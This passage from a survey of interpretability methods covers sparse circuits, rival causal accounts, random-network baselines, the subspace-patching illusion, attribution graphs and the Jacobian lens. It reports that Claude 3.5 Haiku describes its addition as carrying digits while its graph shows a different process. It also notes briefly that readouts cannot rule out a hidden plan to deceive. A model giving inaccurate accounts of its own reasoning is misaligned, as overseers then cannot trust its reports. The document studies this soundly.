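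Each of these accounts is complete only for its task. The main parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283, and the parts that the simplified description leaves out have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day interpreting each by hand. They also concede that mean ablation is an imperfect test and that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing.

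A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense one of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues could not get beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability. They don't expect such models ever to match the leading ones. To work around this, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. On another task the effect was weaker. These results suggest that the two models share a variable, but they don't show that the dense model has the same circuit.

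*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested explanations of single weights in one of OpenAI's sparse models, in a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and in Pythia-70m, a small dense language model. Many of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had explanations that held up under testing, far more than in the dense models. The paper also reports that a large fraction of all the weights is explainable if zeros are included, but this means little because 99.9% of the weights in the sparsest models are zero.

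### From small networks to large ones

Adding and shuffling have exact definitions, and so few inputs that researchers can check every one. Mathematicians had also worked out the sines, cosines and matrices long before anyone used them to describe a network. Nobody has a comparable definition of a good summary, or a list of everything a person might ask a language model to summarise. Work on these small networks shows that training can produce orderly algorithms and that people can recover them, but it doesn't show how much of a large model is orderly.

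ARC argues that fully understanding its tiny networks is practically a prerequisite for fully understanding large language models, because language models can easily do the same tasks. This is a good reason to be sceptical of anyone who claims a complete account of a large model. But a language model may find the second-largest number in a tidier way than a network that has only 16 neurons for it. Gao and colleagues have some evidence that extra size helps, since their models became both more capable and easier to interpret when they made them larger but kept the number of nonzero weights the same.

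They are less hopeful about complex behaviour. Even on optimistic assumptions, they expect its circuits to be extremely large, and they admit that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description. One suggestion is to build a bridged sparse model for a single important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusing a request. Researchers could then try to explain that behaviour in detail without explaining the rest of the model.

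## Checking whether a rival account, or chance, fits as well

A wrong account can pass the same test as a right one. The Clock formula was a fairly good fit for a network that used the Pizza algorithm, and interventions seemed to support an account of group multiplication that could not be true. Researchers caught both mistakes because they had a better account to compare with, which is missing from a paper that tests only one.

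### Counting the accounts of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks so small that they could try a large share of the possible accounts. One of these networks computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of the two inputs, a and b, is 1. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logical operations, for example:

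- (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)
- (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

A mechanistic account has to specify which of these the network uses, and which neurons carry out each step.

Méloux and colleagues looked for accounts in two ways. In the circuit-first search, they ran every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logical operations that matched the neurons' activations. For example, a neuron that adds two binary inputs has an activation of 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR if both 1 and 2 count as "true", and an AND if only 2 does. The choice also has to fit the other neurons in the circuit, which can rule out some combinations. Even so, each circuit had 536 valid interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543 across all 85.

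The algorithm-first search used interchange interventions to test whether the steps of two algorithms for computing XOR could be matched to groups of neurons. Both algorithms reached 100% accuracy, and there were 159 ways to place them in the network.

The totals overstate the disagreement because they count circuits as rivals even if they differ by a single superfluous connection, and they also count different placements of the same algorithm. But two different algorithms with perfect scores are still a real disagreement.

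The number of accounts also grew quickly with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of accounts rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Networks that had to compute several logical functions at once had fewer accounts, at least up to four functions, which suggests spare capacity is part of the cause. A large model that uses most of its capacity might therefore have fewer rival accounts than its size suggests, though nobody has shown this.

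### Rival circuits in language models

Nobody can list every possible account of a language model, but researchers have begun to do this for small groups of its parts. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low, and less common when it was high.

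It is less clear whether such alternatives are different explanations. Makou and colleagues found several circuits for one task in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, but concluded that the circuits compute the same function. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested whether its own alternative circuits were interchangeable and found they were not. Both results can be right, because they come from different circuits. A researcher who finds a second circuit therefore has to test whether it does the same thing as the first.

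*Certified Circuits* (2026) warns that replacing the examples used to find a circuit with others that have the same meaning can produce a substantially different circuit. It proposes guarantees that the circuit will stay stable under such changes.

Two networks that behave identically may have different circuits. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks to track whether the number of 1s in a sequence is odd or even, and all 30 were always right. The researchers then looked in each network for the smallest group of units that carried the answer, meaning that patching the group had the predicted effect more than 90% of the time. The group had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

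### How a flexible map makes any algorithm fit

Causal abstraction depends on a map that translates activations into the account's variables. Researchers usually allow only linear maps, which in effect rotate the activations. The definition doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task fits any network perfectly under five assumptions:

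- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No layer loses information about the input, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The example of adding three numbers shows why this works. With (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (4, 5, 7) as the source, account A (a + b first) predicts 12 after the patch, and account B (b + c first) predicts 13. Since a layer's activations identify the input, a complex enough map can look up the input, compute either a + b or b + c itself, and store the result in one of its variables. After the patch, the map has to translate the mixed variables back into activations, and it can translate them into activations that make the network output 12 for account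 A or 13 for account B. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist, so both accounts pass.

The map also defines the location of the patch, and the researchers train it to produce the outcome they want.

The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps on Pythia models for the task with "Mary" and "John". They tested an algorithm that first determines the order of the names and then picks the right one. Using a nonlinear map, they matched this algorithm perfectly to models with random weights. They also matched it, less accurately, to fully trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task. The theorem doesn't cover these cases because it assumes that the network solves the task.

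Restricting the map to linear functions restores much of the test's value. In the 410-million-parameter model, the linear map's accuracy roughly followed the model's own progress on the task and came close to 100% only after full training. But the restriction assumes that networks store information linearly. If a network stores a variable nonlinearly, a linear search will miss it, and a true account will get a low score.

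The kind of map also mattered in another task, in which a small network compares two pairs of inputs and decides whether both pairs match or both differ. The results of the comparisons seemed to become hard to find in the third layer with linear maps, but were easy to find in every layer with nonlinear ones. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear picture for the language models, but admit that they can't formally justify this. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model, so it may have learned some of the task too.

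Testing on new kinds of input offers some protection against a map that has memorised answers for particular names, because it will fail on names that were not in its training data. A map that has found the model's own variable should pass this test, but the nonlinear map's accuracy was low when the test sentences used new names.

### Dead salmon and untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and ran a standard analysis, which found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested so many regions that some passed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability needs the same kind of check. Researchers should run their whole method on a network that can't contain the mechanism, such as one with random weights, and compare the scores:

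p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of random networks)

If the trained network beats all 20 random ones, p is 1 ÷ 21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The paper applies this to probes on BERT, an older language model. Probes for whether a film review is positive beat random guessing in every layer, but in no layer did they significantly beat probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For parts of speech, only in the middle layers did probes significantly beat those on the random copies. The comparison shows how much information training added, so the other layers may still contain information about parts of speech. The words themselves reveal much of it, and it survives a pass through random layers.

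The test doesn't reject every result. The paper also probed a Pythia model for the latitude and longitude of places, and there the trained layers did clearly better than random ones. The word embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance. Adding random layers reduced this to about 38%, while adding the trained layers increased it slightly.

Sparse autoencoders do badly when results from trained models are compared with results from random ones. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. A language model described each feature, then used the description to judge whether the words marked in a text were the ones that activate the feature. In many settings, the scores were similar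 for trained and random models, particularly the larger ones. The scores fell almost to chance when each occurrence of a word got a new random embedding.

A likely reason is that language is already sparse. Most words are rare, a random network can preserve this pattern, and a feature that responds to a single word, such as *serendipitous*, is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues did find that features in later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of words, while those in random models still responded to only one or a few. The autoencoders may therefore have found something that the trained models learned, but the usual scores can't be used to confirm this.

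Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead, fixing either the directions of its features or when they activate. These baselines scored about as well as fully trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 compared with 0.90) and on editing the model's behaviour (0.73 compared with 0.72). In artificial data with known features, three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, even though they explained about 71% of the variance. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

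### Circuits against random circuits

Circuits have come out of this kind of test better. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, examined six published circuits, two of them in transformers that researchers had compiled from a program. They started with three strict tests:

- The circuit and the model should be equally likely to do better than the other on a random input.
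- After removal of the circuit, what the rest of the model does should be unrelated to the model's normal performance.
- No connection should be superfluous. To judge this, they added random paths to the circuit and measured how little it mattered when they removed a connection from one of those.

Both compiled circuits passed all three tests. Of the four circuits from trained models, an induction circuit passed the last two tests and a circuit for completing code documentation passed only the last. The circuit for "Mary" and "John" and the circuit for choosing a later year failed all three. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the "Mary" and "John" circuit and about half from the later-year circuit without making either less faithful.

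They then compared the circuits with random ones. The "Mary" and "John" circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections, so chance is a very poor explanation of its score. But beating a random circuit is a weak test, since a random circuit will usually miss some part that the task needs. Comparing the circuit with one from another search method, or from the same method run on reworded prompts, is a much better test of whether a rival would do as well.

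Shi and colleagues also warn against relying on the damage from removing a circuit. Removing the "Mary" and "John" circuit did more damage than removing the entire model when they replaced activations with those from an altered sentence, but not when they set them to zero.

### The subspace-patching illusion

An intervention can also change the output as predicted by a route that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a three-neuron network to show how. For an input x, the neurons and the output are

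h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The third neuron carries x to the output. The first also holds x but is disconnected, because nothing uses its value. The second could affect the output but is dormant, because it is always zero.

Suppose the input is 1 and researchers patch in activations from an input of 5. Patching the third neuron changes the output to 5, as it should. Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0), which combines the other two neurons, has the same effect. The sum h₁ + h₂ is 1 for the base input and 5 for the source, so the patch adds 2 to each of these two activations. The activations become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. The patch appears to succeed completely, although neither neuron contributes to the output when the network runs normally. It changes the output because the first neuron, which is disconnected from the output, has different activations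 for the two inputs, and patching along the combined direction uses that difference to activate the second neuron, which is normally dormant.

MLP blocks have plenty of room for this. In GPT-2 small, each block turns 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a direction for the order of the names in the "Mary" and "John" task. They tried an MLP block that the published circuit does not use, and the residual stream, which the circuit does use:

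| What they patched | Reduction in the preference for the right name |
|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP block | 46.7% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| The whole MLP block | −8% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% |

A value above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average. The effect in the MLP block depended mostly on the disconnected part, while the effect in the residual stream did not. Makelov and colleagues even found an effective direction after replacing the MLP block's weights with random ones.

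Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these cases as facts about how networks represent information across neurons. They calculate that even the three-neuron network's uncontroversial third neuron would fail the same check, because the patch gives 1.8 instead of 5 without the neuron's disconnected part.

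That figure depends on using a shortened vector. Patching along the whole line that the vector defines, as Makelov and colleagues describe, gives an output of 5. Patching along the illusory direction also gives 5, because only one combination of neurons affects this network's output. The check therefore can't separate good directions from bad ones in the toy example. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial there, since a change of coordinates swaps the roles.

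The more important dispute is over GPT-2, where Wu, Geiger and colleagues point out that the patch in the MLP block changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time. They consider this a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts usually share a job, so a part that moves the model's preference almost halfway is important. In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues used patches to change facts, for instance making the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and these patches often did change the answer. But they had trained each direction on a single pair of facts, and Wu, Geiger and colleagues object that this training may only produce a direction that returns the other answer.

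Both teams agree about where the information is. When Wu, Geiger and colleagues repeated the search, they found an accuracy of about 4% in the MLP block and 70% in the residual stream. Whatever one calls the effect, a patch that depends on the disconnected part is poor evidence for how the model normally works. In an MLP block, this dependence is easy to check by removing that part.

### If several accounts still fit

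Some researchers accept several accounts of a network, as long as each one predicts its behaviour and helps people control it. Wu, Geiger and colleagues defend their method partly on these grounds, and Méloux and colleagues consider the position reasonable. It assumes that people know in advance which predictions and changes they will need, and that the rival accounts give the same results for those. Someone who only wants to switch a model's answer between two names can accept this, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what the model will do in an unfamiliar situation, where accounts that fit the same tests may give different predictions. Researchers who claim that a method is useful also need to compare it with a randomised version, because it may do no better on a practical task.

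When theories fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler or more unified one. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi build this preference into a framework that draws on several philosophical accounts of good explanation. They apply it to four methods, including sparse autoencoders and causal circuit analysis, and find that current methods often neglect simplicity, unification and general principles. Compact proofs, another of the four, do well on accuracy and simplicity.

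Preferring the simpler account assumes that it is more likely to be true of a trained network, which training doesn't guarantee. For the "Mary" and "John" task, a simpler circuit was more faithful than the full one but left out the backup heads. Simplicity also can't always decide between accounts that fit equally well. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity didn't single out one account in their networks, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to dismiss a completely different account. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a network with two interchangeable pathways, either of which is enough for the task. The two smallest accounts are symmetric, so no general preference can choose between them. Intervening on single parts settles the matter by showing that the network has both pathways.

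Ayonrinde and Jaburi also hold that a trained network contains one idealised explanation of its behaviour. If so, the rivals exist because the tests are too weak, and better tests should eliminate them. This assumes that the network has a single best description and that some feasible experiment would identify it. Méloux and colleagues mention a case from physics that counts against the first assumption. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, so no experiment could show that one is right and the other wrong.

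Better tests are worth developing whether or not there is a single best description. Many of the rival accounts for XOR passed because each search applied only one kind of test, and a stricter test might rule out some of them. If two accounts fit the results of every intervention anyone can think of, a researcher should report both.

### The controls to expect

These checks need not take much computation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that 20 random comparisons can be enough, and that some, such as shuffling the labels, require no retraining. Exploratory work can skip these checks, but a paper that claims to have found a mechanism should include at least the ones that match its claim.

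| Claim | Comparison to expect | Result that undermines the claim |
|---|---|---|
| A probe or autoencoder found something the network learned | The same method on networks with random weights and, for an autoencoder, a partly random version of it | The scores are about the same |
| A circuit carries out a behaviour | Random circuits of the same size, and a new search on reworded prompts | A random circuit does as well, or the new search finds a circuit that works differently |
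| The network follows a particular algorithm | A rival algorithm and an untrained network, both with the same kind of map and the same amount of searching | Either one fits about as well |
| A direction stores a variable | New kinds of input, and a patch without the disconnected part | The effect mostly disappears |
| No other account fits | A deliberate search for alternatives, with a report of how many passed | The search finds one that makes different predictions |

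## Judging a partial account of a large language model

Researchers who study large models usually explain one behaviour at a time and leave out much of the computation. Since 2025, the best-known such accounts have been Anthropic's attribution graphs, which trace how a model produced one token of its answer to one prompt. Researchers make these graphs readable by simplifying the model at almost every step, so a reader needs to know what each step removes.

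### How researchers make an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and applies it to an 18-layer test model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

1. They train a replacement for the MLP blocks, called a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder reads what goes into an MLP block and predicts what comes out, using a few learned features. "Cross-layer" means that a feature at one layer can contribute to the output of the MLP block there and in all later layers.
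2. They choose a prompt and add error terms, which make up the difference between the transcoder's output and that of the real MLP blocks.
3. They freeze the attention patterns. Each head attends to the same positions as it did in the original model, whatever else changes. They also freeze the factors that rescale the residual stream.
4. They calculate the direct influence of each active feature, token and error term on every later feature and on the output: influence = activation of the source × weight from source to target.
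5. They prune the graph, keeping the parts with the most influence on the output.
6. They label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.
7. They return to the original model, suppress or strengthen a group of features, and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

The first step already loses a lot. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, about 235 of them active on an average token, and its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%. On the 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. (Ameisen and colleagues had excluded easy prompts, on which the original was very confident.)

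With the error terms added, the replacement model matches the original's output on the chosen prompt however bad the transcoder is, so the account should be judged by how much of the influence comes from those terms. Suppose a "say Austin" feature gets an input of 2 from a "Texas" feature (an activation of 4 times a weight of 0.5), 1 from a "capital" feature and 1 from an error term. A quarter of its input is then unexplained.

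These gaps compound along a path. If error terms supply a fifth of the input at every step, researchers can trace only 0.8³ = 51% of the influence back to the prompt over three steps. Ameisen and colleagues therefore report two scores. In one of their example graphs, 80% of the input to the important nodes came from features or tokens, but only 61% of the influence on the output came from the prompt along paths with no error terms.

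Pruning removes more. For a prompt that asks for an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87 on the more generous of these measures. The default pruning setting left a graph with 55 nodes, which scored 0.70, and a graph with 27 nodes scored 0.58.

The grouping depends on judgment. In another acronym prompt, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts, and Ameisen and colleagues merged them because only the initial D mattered. They tried to automate this step but found no method that produced all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has since proposed a clustering technique to reduce the manual work.

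### Two-step recall: Dallas, Texas, Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It might have memorised a similar sentence, or it might first work out that the state is Texas. Their graph contains both a path through "Texas" features and a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin". The evidence for the different parts of this account varies:

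| Part of the account | Evidence |
|---|---|
| "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features | Intervention: suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas", and the model named other state capitals |
| A separate group of features prepares the model to name a capital | Intervention: suppressing this group made the model name something other than a capital |
| The model uses the "Texas" step to choose the capital | Intervention: replacing "Texas" features with "California" features changed the answer to Sacramento |
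| A shortcut from "Dallas" also raises the score of "Austin" | Inference from the graph |
| Each group represents what its label says | Mostly inference, from texts that activate the features |
| Attention brings the right information to the end of the prompt | Taken from the original model without explanation |

The California experiment is the most convincing. The researchers found the "California" features on a separate prompt about Oakland, and the account predicted one particular new answer, "Sacramento", which random damage to the model would be unlikely to produce. But the experiment doesn't show how much the original answer depended on the two-step path and how much on the shortcut. The interventions were also stronger than removing a feature, because the researchers set activations to a negative multiple of their normal value.

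Lindsey and colleagues treat an intervention's effect on the model's output as the most important test, because its effects on other features are weaker evidence. The method holds some layers fixed during an intervention, and in those layers the direct effects agree with the graph automatically.

### Addition, and the model's own description of it

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers that 36 + 59 is 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got this, the model wrote that it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph shows a different method with two main paths. One estimates the sum, going from "near 36" and "near 60" to "near 92". The other finds the last digit, going from "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" to "ends in 5". Together, these results give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

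Between the digits and the sum are features for particular combinations, such as "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs an intermediate step like this. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is high enough. If u(a) and v(b) are the contributions of the two numbers, then

[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)]

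A feature that is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. So no feature can detect "the sum is 5" in a single step from the separate numbers.

When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the last-digit path weakened and the "near 92" features stayed mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the ones place. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The interventions are stronger evidence for two partly separate paths than for any rule that determines the exact digits.

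A better test used text with no explicit addition problem. The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year 1995. The volume number ends in 6 and the year before the journal was founded ends in 9, so their sum ends in 5. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with one for 9 + 9, the model's predicted year changed to 1998.

The graph shows no sign that the model carries the 1, but an error term could hide it, so we can only infer that the model doesn't carry. Even if it does carry, its own description of how it adds is incomplete, because it leaves out the path for rough sizes. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a different process.

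The features may also be a misleading way to divide up the computation. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that language models represent numbers as a helix and add them using a method that resembles the small networks' Clock algorithm. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that attribution graphs don't recover this structure. A transcoder is trained to preserve information but not geometry, so it can break a smooth curve into many separate features. The lookup-table account correctly predicts the effects of some interventions, but that doesn't rule out a simpler description in terms of rotation.

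Addition features are also unusually easy to label, because researchers can test each one on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Even so, Ameisen and colleagues had made numerous mistakes when they labelled features from ordinary text, such as taking a feature for 6 + 9 to represent any sum ending in 5. Nobody can list every request a model might refuse, so labels for refusal features are probably less reliable.

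### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the researchers think they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Frozen attention is one of the main reasons for failure. In the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" contributed to this prediction, but not why the model attended to it. This is the same task as ABABA, and the two-head account from 2021 explains it better.

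Error terms can also hide the entire mechanism behind a behavior. When Ameisen and colleagues scrambled the letters in a request for malware, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused it. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what led to the refusal.

Graphs normally include only active features, but a feature can also matter because something has suppressed it. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default and that familiar names suppress. The researchers had to compare a question about Michael Jordan with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin, to find these features.

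Finally, each graph covers one prompt. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compare it to an execution trace, a record of what a program did on one run. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds numbers in general. Combining graphs is difficult because the features are often too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve.

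They also measured how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions in general. The influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. When they made the same change in the replacement model and the original, the effects were reasonably similar one layer later. The differences grew considerably over further layers, so short steps in a graph deserve more confidence than long chains.

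### An earlier study of multiple-choice questions

Attribution graphs explain answers to multiple-choice questions poorly. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph showed that a feature for the token after "(B" led to the answer "B", but it did not show how the model picked that option.

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind had already studied this kind of question in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023). Earlier circuits came from much smaller models, such as GPT-2 small. The researchers counted each attention head and each whole MLP block as one part, and found that 45 parts (32 heads and 13 blocks) accounted for 80% of the total direct push towards the right letter. Patching all 45 together recovered most of Chinchilla's performance on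 six topics it was good at.

One group, the "correct letter" heads, attends from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right option and copies it. Each letter comes before its answer text, and a transformer passes information only forwards, so the letter's position can't contain information about that text. Other heads first carry information from the text of the right answer to the end of the prompt, where the correct letter heads use it to choose the letter.

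Lieberum and colleagues then asked which features the correct letter heads use. They could reduce the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without making the model worse, and guessed that these dimensions stand for "the nth item in a list". If so, the heads should work equally well with other labels. With random letters in place of A, B, C and D, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, the heads didn't seem to contribute at all, though Chinchilla did badly on that version. The description "nth item" is only partly right, and the researchers would not have learned this from the original questions.

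This study explains some of the attention that an attribution graph leaves unexplained. The researchers deliberately left out how Chinchilla determines which answer is correct. They also divided the model into much coarser parts than an attribution graph does, such as whole MLP blocks, each of which can do many things at once.

### Replications and open tools

In May 2025, Anthropic released *circuit-tracer*, a library for making attribution graphs of open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). Users can compute a graph, label it in a browser and intervene on its features. The non-profit EleutherAI released a separate library, and Goodfire built its own version. *CLT-Forge* (2026) added a library for larger-scale training of cross-layer transcoders, which is the step that takes the most resources.

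Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that these tools reproduced many of the original findings. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, a prompt about Dallas activated "Texas" features and then "say Austin" features, again alongside a shortcut. This suggests that the two-step path isn't unique to Claude, but it isn't an independent check of the method, because a weakness of transcoders would affect both results.

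Goodfire's test is more informative in this respect because it used a task that others had already studied by patching. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 has to predict a number above 11. Some of the transcoder's features were sensible, such as one that suppresses numbers below 11 when the first year ends in a number near 11. Another promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. The resulting account differed somewhat from the earlier circuit, mainly because many features responded to only a narrow range of years.

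*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a version of Gemma that also takes images, but human experts still work out the final circuit. Researchers have also proposed extensions that trace attention, which would address one of the method's largest gaps.

### The Jacobian lens

An attribution graph can have hundreds of nodes even after pruning. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, gives a much shorter description. For each activation, it lists the words that the activation tends to make the model write, immediately or later.

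For each layer ℓ, the researchers measure how a small change in the residual stream h at position t affects the final layer at the same position and all later ones. They average the result over positions and 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

They then multiply an activation by J_ℓ and convert the result into a score for every token, as the model does after its last layer. Averaging over prompts matters because a concept may affect the output in a way that is specific to one prompt. An older method, the logit lens, skips J_ℓ and treats every layer as the last. It works well in late layers but often gives meaningless words in earlier ones.

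When the model is given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model uses it, the researchers swap the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the activation. If the activation contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", they change these to 0.5 and 3 and leave everything else unchanged. The model's answer then changes from 8 to 6.

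Across 50 questions of this kind, swapping the intermediate concept for a random alternative produced the matching answer in 70% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept worked in earlier layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model hadn't yet computed the answer at that point. This is evidence against the possibility that the swaps worked only because the direction for "ant" already contains some of the answer "6". These experiments support two-step recall without relying on transcoders or hand-made groups, and they cover many more prompts than Dallas and Oakland.

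A harder test applied the same swap to different questions. If the direction for "France" represents the country, replacing it with the direction for "China" should change the capital, the language and the continent. It did for France and China, but across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the expected answer ranked first in only 76. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Number words did worst, perhaps because the model does simple arithmetic elsewhere or represents small numbers in directions that don't match their words.

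The paper's larger claim is that these representations form something like a global workspace. In the neuroscientific theory of that name, the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once. The evidence comes from 90 two-step questions, in which the researchers split each representation of an intermediate concept into a part that the lens can express and a remainder. The first part made up only about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder.

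Other tasks hardly depend on this part. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while Claude was reading a Spanish passage, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as an author who wrote in the passage's language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The lens shows "Spanish" for both tasks, so a word in the readout doesn't by itself show that the model is using it for the task.

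Neel Nanda replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model in a commentary that Anthropic published alongside those by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. A reader can accept that the lens is useful without accepting the comparison with the brain.

### A readout or a mechanism

By itself, the Jacobian lens only gives a readout. It replaces all the later layers with one average matrix, so it can't show which heads or neurons turned "spins webs" into "spider", or which ones then retrieved the number of legs. Successfully swapping one concept for another shows that the concept affects the answer, and several swaps or patches at different depths can establish the order of the steps. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers of Claude Opus 4.5, and activation patching confirmed that these depths mattered. This account still leaves out the operations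 that connect the intermediate results.

An empty readout is hard to interpret because the lens can't name concepts that take more than one token, and its results are mostly noise in the first third of the model. When Claude breaks lines at a fixed width, it must keep track of each line's length, but no numbers appear in the lens unless someone asks about the length. A safety researcher therefore can't rule out a plan to deceive just because words such as "trick" are absent.

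Ayonrinde and Lindsey presented an improved version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates* (October 2026). They sort each layer's activations into clusters, calculate a separate matrix for each cluster, and combine the matrices using learned weights that mostly discard the noisy clusters. They also use a different rule for passing gradients back through the network and filter out spurious words. In their tests, the new lens was more reliable than the original at finding the intermediate concepts the model used, but they ask readers to treat the results as preliminary. Filtering makes a readout look cleaner even if it is no more accurate, so a comparison should count misleading words as well as missed concepts.

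### When a language model writes the description

Other methods produce sentences instead of a list of words. Researchers can insert an activation into a new prompt that asks for a description, or train a language model to answer questions about activations. The output is much easier to understand, but the describing model may have made it up. Language models can write plausible text about almost anything, and an activation often contains enough information about the original prompt for a good guess. The describing model could write "the model suspects that this is a test" because it recognises a typical test question, even if the original model had no such suspicion.

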